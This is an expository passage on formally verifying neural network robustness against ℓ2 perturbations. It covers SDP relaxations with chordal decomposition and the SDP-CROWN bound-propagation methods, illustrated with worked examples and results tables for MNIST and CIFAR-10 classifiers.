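An ellipsoid has another advantage, which the multiplier count doesn't show. The network reads x only through W⁰x. If the first layer has 100 neurons, we can write x = x\* + Vs + r, where the 100 columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the row space of W⁰ and r is perpendicular to it. The ball's inequality becomes

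ε² − ‖s‖² − ‖r‖² ≥ 0.

The vector r appears nowhere else, so it contributes a separate block −μI to the LMI. This block never affects feasibility, so we can drop it. A ball in 784 dimensions becomes a ball in 100 dimensions with exactly the same bound, and the order of the LMI falls from 985 to 301. A box does not allow this reduction, because its weighted sum of squares mixes s and r unless all the multipliers are equal. The reduction also fails if the user clips the ball to the permitted pixel range.

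### Which entries the input set fills

With the basic ReLU conditions, only the input set contributes terms quadratic in the inputs. A box contributes the diagonal matrix −2Γ, and a ball contributes a multiple of the identity. Both also fill the row and column for the constant 1. A rotated ellipsoid contributes −μAᵀA, and a polytope contributes HᵀΓH. These matrices generally link every pair of inputs, so for 784 inputs they have 307,720 distinct entries instead of the 784 in a diagonal matrix.

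The substitution u = Ax + b turns a rotated ellipsoid into the unit ball, and A⁻¹ can be merged into the first layer. This loses no sparsity if the layer is fully connected, since W⁰ is already dense. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, but the merged matrix could connect every neuron to every input. No such substitution is available for a polytope, because Γ isn't known until the problem is solved.

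### Splitting the LMI by layers

Zeros in the LMI reduce computation if they follow a *chordal* pattern. A graph represents the pattern, with one node per row of the matrix and an edge between two nodes wherever the matrix may have a nonzero entry. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours in the cycle. A *clique* is a group of nodes that are all connected to each other, and it is maximal if no other node can be added. A matrix with a chordal pattern is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices, each with nonzero entries only in the rows and columns of one maximal clique.

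The one-neuron certificate for y ≤ 1 on [−1, 1] already has this form. Its matrix is

[−1 1 0; 1 −2 1; 0 1 −1],

with a zero between x and the constant 1. The graph is the chain x – y – 1, and the matrix splits into two blocks, [−1 1; 1 −1] for (x, y) and the same for (y, 1). These are the two squares in −(x − y)² − (1 − y)².

In a feed-forward network, each layer interacts only with its neighbours and with the constant 1, which interacts with every layer. *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2021) uses this pattern to split a DeepSDP-type problem, and reports a significant speed-up with no loss of accuracy. The survey *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) presents the same idea as a chain with one node per layer, and plots solver times for a digit classifier with two layers of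 64 neurons. LayerSDP also follows this pattern, using smaller matrices for pairs of consecutive layers.

*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) extends the method to output claims that also involve the input, such as a limit on ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖. These claims link the first and last layers, which turns the chain of layers into a ring. The paper restores chordality by adding the last hidden layer to every clique, and proves that the resulting problem, Chordal-DeepSDP, gives the same bounds as DeepSDP.

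Their proof works for any input shape because the first clique contains the whole input layer, but the method doesn't use the zeros that a box or ball leaves between inputs. In a sequel on polynomial constraints, *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023) assume boxes for the inputs and polytopes for the outputs, with one problem per facet. They say other output shapes, such as ellipses, often require a convex approximation. The Schur complement already gives the log det program in (A, b) a convex form. It links the new rows only to the last hidden layer and the constant 1, so an output ellipsoid adds one block of order n_y + 1 plus the width of that layer.

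Splitting by layers helps with depth but not with a wide input layer. The table gives estimates of the computation needed for the network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100, using the sum of the cubed orders as a rough measure. The estimates are for a half-space claim, so the pattern is a chain.

| Encoding | Orders of the LMIs | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Box or ball, one LMI | 985 | 1 |
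| Box, split by layers | 885 and 201 | 0.73 |
| Ball reduced to 100 coordinates, one LMI | 301 | 0.029 |
| Ball reduced and split | 201 and 201 | 0.017 |

Constraints between distant layers destroy the pattern. DeepSDP's slope links are of this type. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave them out for that reason, and because n neurons have n(n − 1)/2 of them. The user therefore has to choose between the decomposition and the links across layers, which tightened DeepSDP's bounds for deeper networks.

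### What the decomposition gained

Xue and colleagues tested their method on networks that predict the motion of a cart with a pole balanced on it. Chaining several copies of a network gives a very deep network that has four inputs and predicts several time steps. The input set was a box, and each SDP gave an upper bound on one output.

DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on a 692 GB server at three time steps, with four hidden layers of 40 neurons per step. The LMI at that size has order 485. Chordal-DeepSDP replaces it with one LMI of order 85 and ten of order 121. A second decomposition, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, splits each middle block further into one of order 81 and one of order 41.

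Xue and colleagues observed no loss of accuracy from the second step but only conjecture that there is none. For half-space claims, the conjecture follows from the same theorem on chordal matrices. Without a link between input and output, the pattern is already a chain of neighbouring layers, and its blocks fit inside the ones that the second decomposition keeps. (The last block has to stay whole, since it holds the link between the last two hidden layers.)

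On smaller networks, with ten neurons per layer, Chordal-DeepSDP and Chordal-DeepSDP-2 were much faster than DeepSDP for up to seven steps, beyond which DeepSDP often ran out of memory. Most of DeepSDP's disadvantage disappeared when a software package rewrote the problem in its dual form before passing it to the solver, which often made DeepSDP more than ten times faster. DeepSDP was then faster than Chordal-DeepSDP on nearly all the larger networks, and faster than Chordal-DeepSDP-2 on sufficiently shallow ones. Chordal-DeepSDP-2 still scaled best, in tests of up to 30 steps, or 120 hidden layers.

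Xue and colleagues call this effect surprising and suspect the solver's internal heuristics, but a simpler explanation is likely the number of equations each form requires. Their solver works with matrix variables linked by linear equations. Writing an LMI of order 485 in that form takes one equation for each of its 117,855 distinct entries, whereas the dual form takes one for each of about 2,000 multipliers. If so, part of the speed-up over the original DeepSDP came from avoiding a poor formulation. The comparison with the rewritten DeepSDP is the fairer measure of the gain from sparsity.

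### Replacing the SDP with a formula

Even with these reductions, SDPs remain too slow for most image classifiers. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider them impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers and hardware. Bound propagation handles networks with millions of neurons because it needs only linear functions.

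To prove that a classifier's margin cᵀf(x) stays positive, a verifier such as α-CROWN works backwards from the output. At each layer, it replaces cᵀReLU(z) with a linear lower bound gᵀz + h that holds on a set containing the pre-activations z. It then substitutes z = Wx + b to get a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and repeats these steps until it reaches the input. There, the minimum has a closed form. For example, the minimum of gᵀx over a ball of radius ρ around x\* is gᵀx\* − ρ‖g‖.

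The tightness of a bound depends on the shape that the verifier uses for z. α-CROWN uses a box, even if the input set is a ball. An example is −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) on the unit disc, where each zᵢ lies in [−1, 1]. The line above the ReLU graph gives −ReLU(zᵢ) ≥ −½zᵢ − ½. Adding the two bounds gives an offset of −1, which is the best possible on the square. But the function touches this bound only at the square's corners, which lie outside the disc. On the disc, the best offset for the same slopes is −1/√2. With n neurons, the offsets are −n/2 for the cube and −√n/2 for the ball, so replacing the ball with a box makes the offset √n times larger in magnitude.

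SDP-CROWN finds an offset for the ball directly, using one multiplier λ > 0 per layer. Fix the slope g, and let ẑ and ρ be the centre and radius of a ball that contains z. By the S-procedure, the smallest value over all z of

cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz − (λ/2)(ρ² − ‖z − ẑ‖²)

is a valid offset. The ball's inequality contains no products of different coordinates, so the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each neuron. Apart from a constant, neuron i contributes

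(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ)zᵢ + (λ/2)zᵢ² if zᵢ ≥ 0,  (gᵢ + λẑᵢ)|zᵢ| + (λ/2)zᵢ² if zᵢ ≤ 0.

The smaller of the two minima is −φᵢ²/(2λ), where φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0}. Adding up the neurons and the constants gives

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (φ₁² + … + φₙ²)/λ].

*SDP-CROWN* derives this formula from the dual of an SDP relaxation of the layer. A conventional SDP would need about n² unknowns for the products of n neurons, whereas this formula adds only one unknown, λ.

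If the ball is centred at zero, the best λ gives h = −ρ‖φ‖, and no larger offset is valid for the same slope. For other centres, the formula stays valid but may be loose.

### Carrying the ball through the network

The formula requires a ball around the pre-activations of every layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, and a weight matrix multiplies it by at most its largest singular value, ‖W‖. The radius at a given layer is therefore at most the input radius times the product of ‖W‖ over all the weight matrices up to that layer. The centre should be the layer's pre-activation at x\*. The appendix of *SDP-CROWN* instead multiplies x\* by the weight matrices without applying the ReLUs, which gives the same centre only if no earlier ReLU sets a negative value to zero.

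The verifier keeps α-CROWN's backward pass and slopes, and replaces only the offsets. It then improves the slopes and multipliers together by gradient steps. Any positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time, and it never has to solve an SDP.

In a small example, the input is a disc of radius 1 around (1, 1), and the network computes f(x) = −|x₁ − x₂| on this disc. The second layer's pre-activations are x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂. Bound propagation with boxes places each of them in [−2, 2] and gives f(x) ≥ −2. SDP-CROWN places the pair in a disc of radius 2 around zero and gives f(x) ≥ −√2. This bound is exact because the network reaches it at the points of the input disc farthest from the line x₁ = x₂.

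### Accuracy and running times

*SDP-CROWN* compares verifiers on 200 test images per network, using one GPU. The table shows the percentage of images verified against ℓ2 perturbations. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. The neuron counts include inputs and outputs. The branch-and-bound column shows the best result from three verifiers that divide the problem into cases or add cutting planes, with branching limited to 300 seconds. The last column uses only the product of the layers' largest singular values, which limits how fast the output can change.

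| Network | Neurons | Attack limit | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch-and-bound | Singular values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 994 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 41% | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 0% (17 s) | 19.5% | 77.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (66 s) | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% | 33% |
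| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 6% | 47.5% |

Linear programs with the ball as an exact input constraint still described each neuron separately, and they did much worse on the networks where they finished. They verified 9% of images on the MLP, at 75 seconds per image, and 10% on the MNIST ConvSmall network, at about 36 minutes per image.

A full SDP verified 53% of images on the MLP, close to the upper limit set by attacks, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for all the other networks. SDP-CROWN's formula is therefore considerably looser than the full SDP on the MLP, though part of the gap may come from the tighter neuron bounds that the full SDP used, which were computed with linear programs.

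The networks also suit the method, because the developers retrained all of them to have small singular values, which keeps the propagated balls small. Bounds computed from the singular values alone then verify most of what SDP-CROWN verifies on the two convolutional MNIST networks. SDP-CROWN's advantage over these bounds is larger on CIFAR-10, at 16 percentage points for ConvLarge.

### Ellipsoids with axes parallel to the coordinates

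A ball has the same radius in every direction, but a weight matrix usually stretches some directions more than others. In the *SDP-CROWN* example used earlier to compare output enclosures, the matrix W = [0.5 0.5; 1.5 −0.5] maps the unit disc to a region that extends 0.71 in the first coordinate and 1.58 in the second. But the smallest disc containing that region has radius 1.62.

The extension encloses the pre-activations in an ellipsoid with axes parallel to the coordinates. Its semi-axes are proportional to the lengths of the rows of W, which are 0.71 and 1.58 here. To contain the image, they have to grow by a common factor κ, the largest singular value of W after dividing each row by its length. In the example, κ = 1.20, so the semi-axes are 0.85 and 1.90. (The paper's caption gives the semi-axes as 0.55 and 1.94. Such an ellipse could not contain the image, which extends 0.71 in the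 first direction.)

An axis-aligned ellipsoid keeps the ball's advantages. Its inequality still has no products of different coordinates, so the offset formula only needs each coordinate rescaled. After a ReLU, each coordinate is no farther from its central value than before, so an ellipsoid with the same semi-axes centered at ReLU(ẑ) contains the layer's outputs. A tilted ellipsoid lacks this property because moving one coordinate closer to its central value can put a point outside the ellipsoid.

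A further extension intersects the ellipsoid with the box of bounds on the individual neurons. It adds one multiplier per neuron, for the line above the ReLU graph. In the example, the intersection removes the four corners of the box, and the number of corners doubles with each added dimension.

### Using the tilted ellipsoid after all

Even the best ellipsoid with parallel axes can be much too wide in directions where the true image is narrow. Chiu and colleagues show that it can be too wide by a factor equal to the condition number of the rescaled weight matrix, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. This ratio is 1.6 in the 2 × 2 example, but it can be arbitrarily large for matrices that nearly flatten some direction. Training that keeps the singular values small makes the problem less apparent, and the original method loses much of its advantage on ordinary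 networks.

Their affine-image version of SDP-CROWN keeps the tilted set {Wx + b} itself, where x ranges over an ellipsoid around the previous layer's outputs. For an ellipsoidal input set, this describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. Each neuron gets its own multiplier λⱼ, and the bound needs a number σ with

λ₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + λₘ(zₘ − ẑₘ)² ≤ σ

on the whole tilted set. In effect, the verifier can enclose the set in a different parallel-axis ellipsoid for every claim, just as a box's multipliers choose the ellipsoid behind a certificate. The original method fixes the ellipsoid's proportions before it knows the claim.

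The smallest valid σ is the largest eigenvalue of M = DWᵀΛWD, where Λ contains the multipliers and D the semi-axes of the previous ellipsoid. Requiring σI − M to be positive semidefinite would bring back a dense LMI at every layer. Chiu and colleagues use a simpler bound, based on the fact that for any positive weights lᵢ, no eigenvalue of M exceeds the largest of the row sums

Mᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|.

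The verifier optimises the weights along with the multipliers. For the 2 × 2 example with λ = (0, 1), the matrix M = [2.25 −0.75; −0.75 0.25] has a largest eigenvalue of 2.5. Equal weights give σ = 3, while weights of 3 and 1 give the exact value of 2.5. With λ = (1, 0), equal weights give the exact value of 0.5. The cruder condition behind the original method, which multiplies ‖WD‖² by the largest λⱼ, gives 2.62 in both cases.

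For convolutional layers, M is sparse because two inputs interact only if some filter window covers both. With a 4 × 4 window, each input interacts only with positions in a 7 × 7 neighbourhood. The GPU code computes only the corresponding entries of M.

The new version also chooses the slopes g freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. On the networks with small singular values, it verified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more images than the original. The gains were much larger on five networks trained without that restriction:

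| Network | ℓ2 radius | Attack limit | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | With branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 98% | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
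| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

On these networks, the product of singular values verified no images, and α-CROWN verified at most 5%. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers verified between 2.5% and 30.5%.

A better shape accounts for only part of the improvement. In plots of the average margin, freeing the slopes tightened the original method's bounds, adding the tilted set tightened them further, and optimising the weights lᵢ gave the tightest bounds. Chiu and colleagues do not report verified accuracy for these intermediate versions. They also used the tilted set only at the first layer of these networks, where it is exact. The results therefore don't show how much it would help at deeper layers, where it includes errors from earlier layers.
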